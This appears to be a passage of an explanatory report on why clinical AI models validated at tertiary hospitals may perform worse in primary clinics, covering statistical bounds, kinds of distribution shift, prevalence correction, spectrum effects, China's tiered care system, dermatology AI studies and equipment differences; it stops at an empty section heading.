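# Distribution shift in clinical AI: why a model validated at leading hospitals may fail in primary clinics

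## What the i.i.d. assumption promises, and how hospitals and clinics differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data used to build a model and that of the data it receives in use. In medicine the term mostly concerns predictive models, which take a chest scan, a photograph of the retina or a set of blood results and return a diagnosis or a risk. Developers usually build these models with data from large, well-equipped hospitals, but many of the patients who might benefit go to a village clinic, a community health centre or a general practice instead. A model that scored well in the hospital's own test can do worse there, even if the test was sound, because the score holds only for patients from the same distribution as the test cases.

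In this report, the source site is the hospital or hospitals whose data trained the model, and the target site is the hospital or clinic that will use it. A tertiary hospital is a large specialist hospital that receives referred and severe cases. A primary clinic is a patient's first point of contact with the health system.

### Training, testing and the expected error

Most medical AI models are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect labelled cases, each pairing an input X with a known answer Y, such as a photograph of a mole and its biopsy result. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes how machine-learning researchers divide these cases into training, validation and test sets. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions fit the labels in the training set. During training, developers check the model on a smaller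 validation set to detect when it starts to fit peculiarities of the training cases. They use the held-out test set only after training, to measure performance on cases the model has never processed. Developers who use the test set repeatedly while improving the model can end up with an unrealistically good score.

The score itself is an average. For a model f and n test cases, the measured error is the share of cases that f gets wrong:

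$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)\neq y_i\right]$$

A hospital already knows the diagnoses of these n patients. It wants to know the expected error R(f), the average error over all future patients. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists the conditions under which the measured error is a valid estimate of the expected error. The test cases must have played no part in building the model, there must be enough of them, and they must be independent samples from the distribution for which the expected error is defined. Applied to the whole life of a medical model, the last condition becomes the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that training cases and future cases come independently from the same probability distribution.

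### What the assumption buys

Under that assumption a fairly small test gives a firm guarantee. Each test case contributes a 1 if the model is wrong and a 0 if it is right. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far the average of n independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value: the chance of a gap of t or more is at most 2exp(−2nt²). Set that chance equal to a small number δ, solve for t, and the result is the hold-out bound that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis on why neural networks work on new data, takes as its starting point. With probability at least 1 − δ,

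$$\left|\hat R(f)-R(f)\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 2,000 test cases and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ln(40) is 3.69, and the right-hand side is 0.0304. A model that classified 92% of those cases correctly therefore has a true accuracy between roughly 89% and 95%. With 500 cases the margin is 6.1 points, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 cases. The formula doesn't depend on the disease or the model's inner workings, so the same calculation applies to a logistic regression and a network with a billion parameters.

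All this applies to a single distribution. Another 10,000 cases from the same hospital would narrow the margin of error around the model's estimated accuracy there, but would not show how accurate it is at a clinic 200 kilometres away. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that neither a dataset's size nor its demographic balance can establish on its own that it represents the setting where the model will be used. Establishing that requires comparing the patients, disease prevalence, sampling and measurement at the two places.

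The "independent" half of the assumption fails as well. Suppose the 2,000 test cases are retinal photographs of 500 people, four of each. The model's predictions for one person's photographs tend to be right or wrong together, so Hoeffding's bound has to be calculated with 500 independent units, which doubles the margin. Patients of one hospital also resemble each other, because they live in the same region, came in under the same referral rules, and have records produced by the same doctors and machines. This resemblance does little harm when estimating how the model will do at that hospital, since next year's patients will share most of it. But for estimating how the model will do at hospitals in general, the 2,000 patients amount to a single draw from the population of hospitals. With n = 1 the formula gives a margin of 136 percentage points, which is too wide to provide any information.

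### What remains when the distribution changes

Call the distribution at the source site P and the distribution at the target site Q, both over pairs of input and label. One guarantee survives even if P and Q differ in an unknown way. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event:

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_{B}\left|P(B)-Q(B)\right|$$

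The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without overlap. "The model is wrong" is one such event, so its probability cannot differ between the two sites by more than d. Hence, for error that counts each case as 0 or 1,

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+d(P,Q)$$

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a version of the bound with a separate term for a change in the labelling rule. Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, give the bound for inputs and labels jointly. Both papers define the distance as twice the one used above, and Siry and colleagues show that the bound also holds with the distance halved.

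The bound is correct but usually too loose to be reassuring. Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients and 3% of a clinic's have a disease, and that sick patients are alike in both places, as are healthy patients. The distance is then 0.27, so for a model that errs on 5% of the hospital's patients, the bound allows an error rate of up to 32% at the clinic. Calling every clinic patient healthy would give an error rate of only 3%. Yet if the model misjudges sick and healthy patients equally often, its actual error rate at the clinic is still 5%. In an example from Siry and colleagues, with two partly overlapping mixtures of bell curves, the distance is 0.62, so a source error of 5% guarantees only that the target error stays below 67%, while a coin toss would be wrong about 50% of the time.

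Ben-David and colleagues give two reasons why the bound is of limited use. Nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, so a clinic could not calculate it. The distance also covers every possible event, while the errors of a real model form a much narrower family. They propose a divergence that counts only the events on which two models of the same type disagree. Researchers can approximate it without labels, essentially by training a classifier to tell the hospital's inputs from the clinic's. The worse the classifier does, the closer the two sites are. But the improved bound has an extra term, the combined error at both sites of the best single model of that type. Calculating this term requires diagnoses from the clinic, and the term is large in the cases that matter, where the same image means different things at the two sites. Siry and colleagues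 doubt that such classical theory will yield realistic bounds for deep neural networks, which can fit even random labels.

Without assumptions about what has changed, very little can be guaranteed mathematically about how a model will perform in a clinic. Castro and colleagues call learning from the training set "arguably pointless" in that situation, because performance in use could be arbitrarily poor. Making progress requires asking which part of the distribution differs.

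### Three kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) is how likely the disease is given the input. P(Y) is the prevalence of the disease, and P(X|Y) describes what sick and healthy patients look like in the data.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Castro and colleagues give an example from dermatology. Doctors order a biopsy only when a mole looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels contains few ordinary moles, whereas a primary clinic sees mostly ordinary ones. A mole of a given appearance may carry the same risk in both settings, but the mix of appearances differs. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* gives a similar example with computed tomography (CT) scans. When researchers discard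 noisy scans, they change the distribution of images but not the relation between an image and the tumour's volume.

The learned relation stays valid here, but the average error can still change because each kind of input now has a different weight in the average. If most of the clinic's patients have inputs that were rare in training, where the model is weaker, its errors on those inputs count for more. Castro and colleagues point out that there is no guarantee for inputs that never occurred in training.

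*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes a looser definition of covariate shift that covers any change in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes, because an unmeasured factor can easily affect both. Pure covariate shift, in which only P(X) changes, may therefore be rare in medicine. The strict definition is still more useful for tracing a failure. If P(Y|X) has not changed, developers can improve the model without new diagnoses by giving more weight to training cases that resemble the clinic's.

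Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), the share of patients who have the disease, while diseased and healthy patients each look the same as before. Hospital admission is an obvious cause, since hospitals select people for being ill. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* shows how much the share of malignant cases can vary even between research collections: 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, iCAD. Ages also differed, so prevalence was not the only change. iCAD has only two benign masses, too few to estimate how often the model raises a false alarm.

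Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and outcome. Castro and colleagues imagine an international project in which health centres use different grading scales, or in which trainees label the images at one centre and senior radiologists label them at another. The same scan then receives different labels, and a model trained on one centre's labels can be wrong by another's standards. The researchers see no clear solution unless one knows how the labelling differs, and expect that somebody may have to relabel part of the data.

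By Bayes' rule, a prevalence shift also changes P(Y|X), because a given shadow on a scan is more likely to be cancer where cancer is common. But P(X|Y) stays the same, so someone who knows the new prevalence can correct the predicted risks by arithmetic. This correction is impossible when P(X|Y) changes because the meaning of the image or the label has changed.

Which factor is likely to stay the same depends on the causal relationship between the image and the label. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A radiologist's reading could have been different, but a biopsy result could not, since the disease produces both the biopsy result and the image's appearance. Prevalence shift is therefore the natural thing to look for when labels come from sources like biopsies, and covariate and concept shift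 when people assign labels by eye.

In practice, moving a model from one site to another combines several kinds of shift. In another of Castro and colleagues' examples, researchers train a prostate cancer model on sharp images from a 3-tesla MRI scanner, mostly of younger men, and hospitals then use it on 1.5-tesla machines for patients of other ages. The model may also have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk. Image quality would then be a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label at the source site for reasons unrelated to the disease.

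### Measures of accuracy

The share of correct answers is a poor summary of a model's performance in medicine. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a model flags 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy people, it is right in 900 cases. A rule that flags nobody is also right in 900 cases, but it misses every patient with the disease. Clinical studies therefore report other measures.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
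|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of diseased patients whom the model flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients whom the model correctly passes | 810 of 900, or 90% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 90 of 180, or 50% |
| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one | Depends on the scores; 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect |
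| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies | Good if, of patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 have the disease |

Most models produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a patient is flagged. A lower threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it doesn't require a threshold, but it also doesn't measure calibration. If the predicted risks were accurate, halving them all would make them wrong without changing the AUROC.

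Hoeffding's margin applies to these measures too, but with a smaller n. Sensitivity, for example, is calculated only from patients who have the disease. If only 100 of 2,000 test patients have it, the margin for sensitivity is 13.6 percentage points, compared with 3 for overall accuracy.

### Kinds of validation

In clinical research, "validation" means testing a finished model, and is unrelated to the validation set that developers monitor during training. Internal validation uses held-out cases from the source site. Developers often split one hospital's records at random to obtain these cases, which makes the training and test sets alike. Mukundan and colleagues observe that the same artefact can then appear in both sets, so a model can pass the test without the competence people credit it with.

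External validation uses cases from a site that supplied no training data. In third-party validation, a body independent of the developer runs the test on data the developer does not control. Local validation tests the model at the target site, on that site's own patients and equipment. These categories overlap because external and local validation are defined by where the cases come from, and third-party validation by who runs the test. Both external and third-party validation can rely entirely on data from tertiary hospitals, without testing the model in a primary clinic. Only local validation draws its cases from Q, so the Hoeffding margin applies to the clinic as long as its patients and methods stay the same.

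### Tiers of care

The expected size of the shift depends on how a country divides patients between hospitals and primary clinics. China's State Council General Office (2015) set out a hierarchical system that was to be broadly in place by 2020. Patients with common illnesses would be encouraged, but not required, to go first to a primary institution, and hospitals would refer patients to higher or lower levels of care as needed.

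*Integrated Implementation Strategies to Promote the Use of AI-Assisted Diagnostic Software* (Liao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the tiers. Community health centres in cities and village clinics in the countryside provide basic care and prevention and manage common illnesses. Secondary hospitals treat moderately complex cases, and tertiary hospitals treat severe ones. According to *医药“下基层”号角吹响*, a China Securities Journal report by Dai Xiaohe (戴小河, 2015), under the policy urban secondary hospitals also take patients recovering after treatment at a tertiary hospital. County hospitals handle common diseases and emergencies locally and refer difficult cases to higher-tier hospitals.

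The National Health Commission's statistical bulletin for 2024, *2024年我国卫生健康事业发展统计公报* (2025), lists 4,111 tertiary hospitals, 12,294 secondary hospitals and 1,040,023 primary institutions, of which 570,410 are village clinics. The commission's *China sees wider healthcare access as system continues to grow* (2026) reports 10.65 billion visits across the health system in 2025. Primary institutions received 52.6% of them, according to the commission's head, Lei Haichao (CGTN, 2026). That is about 5.6 billion visits a year to the institutions where medical AI has the shortest record.

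In practice, the sorting is incomplete. Liao and colleagues report that many patients doubt the quality of care at the lower tiers and go straight to tertiary hospitals. Dai wrote in 2015 of people with colds queueing at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, one of the country's most famous. In April 2026 the State Council's General Office issued further measures to speed up the tiered system, according to GMT8 Press' *By 2025, the proportion of primary medical visits within counties* (2026). Because some patients bypass the lower tiers, the "tertiary data" used to develop a model can describe rather different groups of patients. Records from a crowded outpatient department in Beijing may include plenty of mild illness, while records from the same hospital's wards will not.

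The United Kingdom controls access to specialists more strictly. People register with a general practice, and outside emergencies most see a hospital specialist only after a general practitioner refers them. One would therefore expect the difference in how ill patients are to be larger between a British hospital clinic and nearby practices than between a Chinese outpatient department and nearby health centres.

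### Where medical AI starts

Wu You of Tsinghua University's medical school told China Daily (*Digitized medical services scale up, but real-world performance remains uneven*, 2026) that AI systems usually start as pilots in large tertiary hospitals, which are also deeply involved in developing and validating them. The systems then spread gradually to regional networks, and direct adoption in primary care is still limited. She said hospitals tend to adopt AI first for tasks with standardised data, heavy workloads and fairly controllable risks, such as reading CT and MRI scans.

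Liao and colleagues attribute the concentration in tertiary hospitals to their budgets and information technology. China Daily adds that medical practice assumes a doctor can judge the AI's output and correct it when necessary, which clinics with less training and fewer resources cannot always ensure. More funding for equipment would not remove this obstacle.

Even leading hospitals are not a good match for much of this software. Clinicians, administrators and vendors told Liao and colleagues that much of it was designed to screen whole populations, and that it performed poorly on the complex cases in which tertiary hospitals specialise. Liao and colleagues' own project aimed to bring a lung-nodule program to lower-tier facilities. They used a 211-bed secondary hospital in Beijing because most community health centres in China lack sufficient imaging equipment to run such a program.

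## Patients: how prevalence and severity change a model's accuracy

Most patients reach a tertiary hospital because a doctor elsewhere suspected that something was wrong. Referred patients are therefore more likely to be ill than patients who were not referred, and they also differ in other ways.

Suppose 10,000 people visit primary clinics with a symptom that occasionally indicates a serious disease. Two hundred of them have the disease, 40 in an advanced form and 160 in an early one. Early disease is hard to recognise, so the clinics' doctors refer all 40 advanced cases to the hospital but only 10 early ones, along with 117 people without the disease whose symptoms worried them. About 30% of the hospital's 167 patients have the disease, compared with 2% in the clinics, and 80% of the hospital's cases are advanced, compared with 20% in the clinics. The hospital's patients without the disease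 are also unusual, because doctors chose those 117 from 9,800 for looking ill.

In practice, not all patients reach tertiary hospitals by referral. Some arrive as emergencies. Others bypass the lower tiers, and these patients make a hospital's case mix (its patients' ages, severity, other illnesses and reasons for attending) more like a clinic's.

### One model, two groups of patients

A hypothetical model detects 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones, and correctly classifies 90% of healthy people as healthy. Among 1,000 patients at the hospital, 240 have advanced disease and 60 have early disease. The model flags 228 of the advanced cases and 36 of the early ones, so its sensitivity is 264 out of 300, or 88%. It also flags 70 of the 700 healthy patients. Of the 334 flagged patients, 264 are ill, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 79%.

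Among the 10,000 clinic patients, the same model flags 38 of the 40 advanced cases and 96 of the 160 early ones. Sensitivity falls to 67% (134 of 200). The model also flags 980 of the 9,800 healthy people, so only 134 of the 1,114 flagged patients are ill, a PPV of 12%.

Changing prevalence and severity one at a time separates their effects:

| Prevalence | Advanced / early cases | Sensitivity | PPV |
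|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (hospital) | 80 / 20 (hospital) | 88% | 79% |
| 30% (hospital) | 20 / 80 (clinic) | 67% | 74% |
| 2% (clinic) | 80 / 20 (hospital) | 88% | 15% |
| 2% (clinic) | 20 / 80 (clinic) | 67% | 12% |

Prevalence accounts for nearly all of the fall in PPV, while severity accounts for all of the fall in sensitivity. The model would miss 24 of the clinics' 200 diseased patients if they had the hospital's mix of cases, but it misses 66 with the clinics' own mix. The share of correct answers doesn't reveal either change because it is almost the same in the hospital (89.4%) and the clinics (89.5%).

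A negative result is more reliable for a clinic patient than for a hospital patient. Of patients with negative results, 5.4% are ill at the hospital and 0.7% at the clinics, because illness is much less common among clinic patients overall.

### Correcting for prevalence

If only the prevalence differs, a short calculation can correct the model's predicted risks. Write π<sub>P</sub> for the prevalence at the source site and π<sub>Q</sub> for the prevalence at the target site. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, gives the risk for a hospital patient with input x:

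$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}\times\frac{\pi_P}{1-\pi_P}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common this input is among diseased patients than among healthy ones. The second is the prior odds, the odds of disease before anyone looks at the input. In a pure prevalence shift P(X|Y) stays the same, so the likelihood ratio is the same at the clinic and only the prior odds change. Dividing the clinic's equation by the hospital's removes the likelihood ratio:

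$$\text{odds}_Q(x)=\text{odds}_P(x)\times\frac{\pi_Q/(1-\pi_Q)}{\pi_P/(1-\pi_P)}$$

In the example, the prior odds are 2/98 at the clinic and 30/70 at the hospital, a ratio of 1/21. A predicted risk of 50% at the hospital means odds of 1, which become 1/21 at the clinic, or a risk of about 4.5%. A patient with a 90% risk at the hospital would have a 30% risk at the clinic. A patient would need a predicted risk of 95.5% on the hospital's scale to have a 50% risk at the clinic.

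The correction requires predicted risks that were accurate at the hospital and a reasonable estimate of the clinic's prevalence. It multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same number, so the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. It cannot help find cases that the model ranks too low.

It also requires that P(X|Y) has not changed, and in the example this condition fails. The inputs of diseased patients are a mixture:

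$$P(x\mid \text{diseased})=w\,P(x\mid \text{advanced})+(1-w)\,P(x\mid \text{early})$$

The weight w is 0.8 at the hospital and 0.2 at the clinic. Even if advanced disease looks the same in both places, and early disease does too, a typical diseased patient looks different. For a flagged patient, the correction lowers the hospital's 79% to 15%, but the true figure is 12%. The error is more serious for patients the model does not flag. The correction puts their risk at 27 in 10,000, but it is actually 74 in 10,000.

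A model that predicts three outcomes (healthy, early disease and advanced disease) would allow a separate correction for each stage. Between hospital and clinic, the odds of advanced disease against health would fall 84-fold, while the odds of early disease would fall only about fivefold. The single factor of 21 is therefore too small for advanced disease and too large for early disease. But developers would need training labels that record severity. The correction would also require knowing how many early cases the clinic sees, which is difficult when those are the cases doctors overlook.

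### The spectrum effect

Researchers knew long before medical AI that a change in case mix can change a test's sensitivity or specificity, which is called a spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 article by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who warned that studies with too narrow a range of patients could misrepresent a test's performance in practice.

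Usher-Smith and colleagues show by simulation how a test's sensitivity and specificity can change with prevalence. They define a disease by a threshold on a continuous trait, as diabetes is defined by blood glucose, and give the test some measurement error. The errors mostly affect people close to the threshold. As the simulated population becomes healthier on average, a larger share of its remaining cases lie just above the threshold, so sensitivity falls. Most healthy people are now far below it, so specificity rises. The two measures varied by about 30% across the simulated range of prevalence.

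Spectrum effects also change the overall AUROC, which is the average of the values for advanced and early disease, weighted by how common each is. If a model has an AUROC of 0.97 for advanced disease and 0.85 for early disease, the overall figure is about 0.95 with the hospital's mix and 0.87 with the clinic's. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a multicentre test of ovarian-cancer models in which 26% of tumours were malignant at specialist oncology centres and 10% elsewhere. Every model had a higher AUROC at the oncology centres, which is consistent with a spectrum effect, though the centres may have differed in other ways.

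The largest distortions can come from studies that recruit the ill and the healthy separately. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection, evaluated on 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients were infected, the doctor would conclude from these figures that a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection. A second study, in a general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which lower that chance to 50%.

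The evidence for this distortion is less precise. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, which covers 487 test evaluations, estimates that comparing severe cases with healthy controls multiplies the diagnostic odds ratio by 4.9. That ratio is the odds of a positive result among diseased people divided by the odds among healthy people. The confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are compatible with no inflation.

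### Specificity can rise or fall

The worked example used a specificity of 90% in both places, but specificity can differ between them. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* explains that specificity depends on what other conditions patients without the disease may have.

Referral is one reason to expect higher specificity at the clinic. Many hospital patients without the disease have a condition that resembles it, and these look-alikes cause false alarms. Suppose the model correctly clears 85% of look-alikes and 95% of other patients without the disease. If half of the hospital's patients without the disease are look-alikes, specificity there is 90%. If only a tenth are look-alikes at the clinic, specificity rises to 94% and PPV rises from 12% to about 19%.

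On the other hand, clinic patients can have minor conditions that are rare in hospitals and in the training data. A model may mistake these for the disease. If that lowered specificity to 86%, PPV would be about 9%. When so few patients have the disease, this four-point drop in specificity lowers PPV more than the fall in sensitivity from 88% to 67% does.

*Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared the accuracy of 13 tests in referred and unreferred patients, using 156 studies from nine systematic reviews. None of the tests had both lower sensitivity and higher specificity in unreferred patients, the change researchers usually expect when a test moves from hospital to primary care. In these patients, seven tests had higher sensitivity and lower specificity, two had higher values of both,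 and four had lower values of both. The differences in sensitivity ranged from 22 percentage points lower, for ultrasound of the sinuses, to 30 points higher, for fits of coughing as a sign of whooping cough.

Many of these differences could be due to chance, because the confidence intervals of the two settings overlapped for six of the seven signs and symptoms. Vijfschagt and colleagues also cite a much larger analysis of more than 550 meta-analyses, in which higher prevalence did go with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. They note that most earlier work of this kind drew on hospital studies. That work may therefore describe differences between groups of referred patients better than differences between clinic and hospital patients.

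Some of these explanations wouldn't apply to software. A general practitioner who fears missing a melanoma may call more moles suspicious than a dermatologist would, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. A model with a fixed threshold cannot become more cautious. Laboratory tests with fixed cut-offs are a closer comparison. Among them, faecal calprotectin, a stool test for gut inflammation, had the least encouraging results. At the lower of two cut-offs, its sensitivity was 7 percentage points lower in unreferred patients than in referred ones, and its specificity was 19 points lower. At the higher cut-off, sensitivity was 11 points lower and specificity was unchanged.

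The British guideline body NICE approved the calprotectin test for general practice solely on evidence from secondary care, as Freeman, Willis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*. They later found 38 relevant studies, five of them from primary care. *Faecal calprotectin to detect inflammatory bowel disease* reports lower sensitivity in those five than in all studies together.

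### Dermatology AI in primary care

The evidence for skin-cancer software has a similar gap. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning algorithms for early detection of skin cancer* (Jones, Matin and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 272 studies, published from January 2000 to August 2021, that might be relevant to primary care. Only two used data from unreferred people. In 239 the data came from referred or high-risk patients, and in the other 31 the origin was unclear.

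Neither study tested a model on a clinic's own patients. One predicted the risk of non-melanoma skin cancer from answers to a US national health survey, without images. Its model had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 63%. The other study combined photographs from users of a smartphone app with images from earlier studies in specialist care. Its model had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 78%.

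The tasks were often unsuitable as well. A general practitioner mainly has to decide which lesions need a referral or a biopsy, but only six of the 272 studies trained a model to do that. In 44 studies, at least half of the lesions were malignant. For a model trained on equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, the prior-odds ratio for a clinic with 2% prevalence is 1/49, so a predicted risk of 50% would become 2%. Jones and colleagues advised against widespread adoption in primary care until somebody had shown that the models work in populations with little skin cancer. However, they cite one experiment in which researchers varied the share of malignant lesions in the test set, and AI outperformed expert clinicians on the sets with more benign lesions.

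One practical reason for the shortage is that finding 100 cancers takes 5,000 patients at 2% prevalence, but only about 330 at a hospital with 30% prevalence.

Later work has only partly filled the gap. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies, published by July 2025, that collected and assessed cases as patients came in. Nine admitted only lesions that were pigmented, melanocytic or already suspected of being melanoma, which excluded many of the benign lesions seen in routine practice. Among the studies that tested AI alone, melanoma's share of cases ranged from about 2% to 32%.

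The few trials in primary care have been small or have given conflicting results. *Exploring the potential of artificial intelligence in improving skin lesion diagnosis* describes a feasibility study of 100 consecutive patients in Catalonia, a group that would include two cancers if the prevalence were 2%. *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot in three Dutch general practices to find out whether a larger study would be feasible. According to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Swedish primary care doctors using a smartphone app detected every invasive melanoma in their study. In a semi-urban setting in India, a different app included the right diagnosis among its top three suggestions for 86% of cases across 12 groups of skin disease, but its sensitivity for malignant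 tumours was 10%.

The most detailed analysis of patient differences is *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025), from Google and Stanford University. The researchers took a model developed on telemedicine cases and tested it on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area, 89% of them primary care facilities. The model receives up to six photographs and some medical history, and ranks 419 possible conditions. The main measure was top-3 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's three highest-ranked conditions included a dermatologist panel's first choice.

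The model's top-3 accuracy was 82.6% on held-out cases from its original sources, but at the clinics it was 73.6% for photographs taken by clinicians and 70.7% for those taken by patients. The clinics had more skin infections, while the development data had more inflammatory conditions, contact dermatitis and neoplasms (growths such as moles).

Rikhye and colleagues then resampled the clinic cases to match the mix of conditions in the development data. Accuracy rose to 83.6% for clinicians' photographs, which closed the gap, and to 79.1% for patients' photographs, which closed about 70% of it. They concluded that the unexpected mix of conditions had lowered the model's accuracy. Adjusting the model's scores to the clinics' mix recovered 4 and 8 points, respectively.

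They also did the reverse calculation, which gave a smaller effect. When they resampled the held-out development cases to match the clinics, accuracy fell only to 78.9%. By that measure, the mix of conditions explains about 40% of the gap for clinicians' photographs and 30% for patients' photographs. Both calculations can be right if the model's accuracy at the clinics held steady on the conditions most common in its training data but fell on the conditions the clinics saw most. In that case, P(X|Y) differed for some conditions, and correcting for prevalence alone would not be enough. The confidence intervals span several points in each direction, so these shares are uncertain.

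Raw accuracy also did not show that one group of cases was harder than the other. Stanford's dermatologists agreed with the panel in 79% of cases with clinicians' photographs and 87% of those with patients' photographs. The model's accuracy was similar on both, so it trailed the dermatologists by 5 points on the first group and 17 on the second.

Even these cases were selected, because they came from a system clinicians use to ask dermatologists for advice. The data did not include skin problems that the clinics' own doctors handled without help.

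### Age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses

Rikhye and colleagues found no association between the model's errors and age, sex or skin type. The skin type result is weak evidence for patients with dark skin, because only 63 of the patients with a known skin type had one of the two darkest types. With 63 people, the Hoeffding margin is 17 points. Jones and colleagues had also found that few studies included lesions on darker skin.

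Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, body mass index, pain and whether they had recently fallen, the AUROC fell to 0.67. Part of the original score had come from differences in these characteristics between the two groups. In a clinic where patients are more alike in these respects, the model would have less information to distinguish those with fractures from those without.

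A patient's other illnesses can have a similar effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but 3.8 in those with higher pressure. If someone had a 30% chance of disease before the test, a positive result would raise it to 88% in the first group and 62% in the second.

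## Equipment: how cameras and scanners change the image and reveal the hospital

One patient can produce very different images at a hospital and at a clinic. Write Z for the patient's anatomy and g for everything that happens between the anatomy and the model's input. Each site s has its own g:

$$X=g_s(Z)$$

Even if a clinic's patients matched the hospital's in disease prevalence and severity, P(X|Y) would still differ because g differs. The clinic's equipment may lose the detail a model needs to tell sick patients from healthy ones. Equipment also leaves marks in the image that identify the site, and a model can learn to use those marks as a shortcut.

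### From patient to pixels

When a hospital takes a retinal photograph, a nurse widens the patient's pupils with eye drops, the patient rests their chin on a support, and a trained photographer operates a table-top camera. A computer stores the file, and software resizes it for the model. Clinics often do nearly all of these steps differently.

| Step | Tertiary hospital | Clinic or community screening | Effect on the pixels |
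|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Dilated pupil | Undilated pupil | Less light returns from the retina, so the image is darker, with shadows at the edge |
| Device | Table-top camera | Handheld camera or phone | Motion blur, different colours and sharpness |
| Operator | Trained photographer | Nurse or field worker | More images off-centre or out of focus |
| Settings | Fixed protocol | Often automatic | Brightness, contrast and noise vary between patients |
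| Storage | Full-quality archive | Sometimes compressed for a slow connection | Fine detail disappears, and faint square blocks can appear |
| Preprocessing | Software tuned to these images | The same software | Cropping and rescaling may suit the new images badly |

The colours in a scanned tissue slide depend on the laboratory's dyes and staining times as well as the scanner. *Cross-domain dynamic routing decoders for multi-domain generalization in ultrasound imaging* lists the operator's skill, the patient's anatomy and the machine's settings as causes of uneven ultrasound image quality.

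Clinic X-rays are sometimes better than hospital ones. Hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to leave the ward, while outpatients stand in front of a fixed unit. A portable machine usually sends the beam from front to back, which enlarges the heart's shadow. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) uses three collections of chest X-rays that differ in their share of front-to-back images. Such images make up 38% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 84% of the Stanford images whose view was recorded, and none of those from two hospitals in Hanoi. A model trained on X-rays from hospital wards may therefore misjudge the size of a heart at a clinic, even if the clinic's X-rays are better than those it was trained on.

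The effect of changing scanners also depends on the type of scan. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) examined 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanner change, and performance fell in 11. On average, it fell most for MRI models, less for X-ray models and very little for CT models. One likely reason is that CT scanners convert their measurements to a standard density scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, whereas brightness in an MRI scan has no fixed unit.

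### When the image loses the disease

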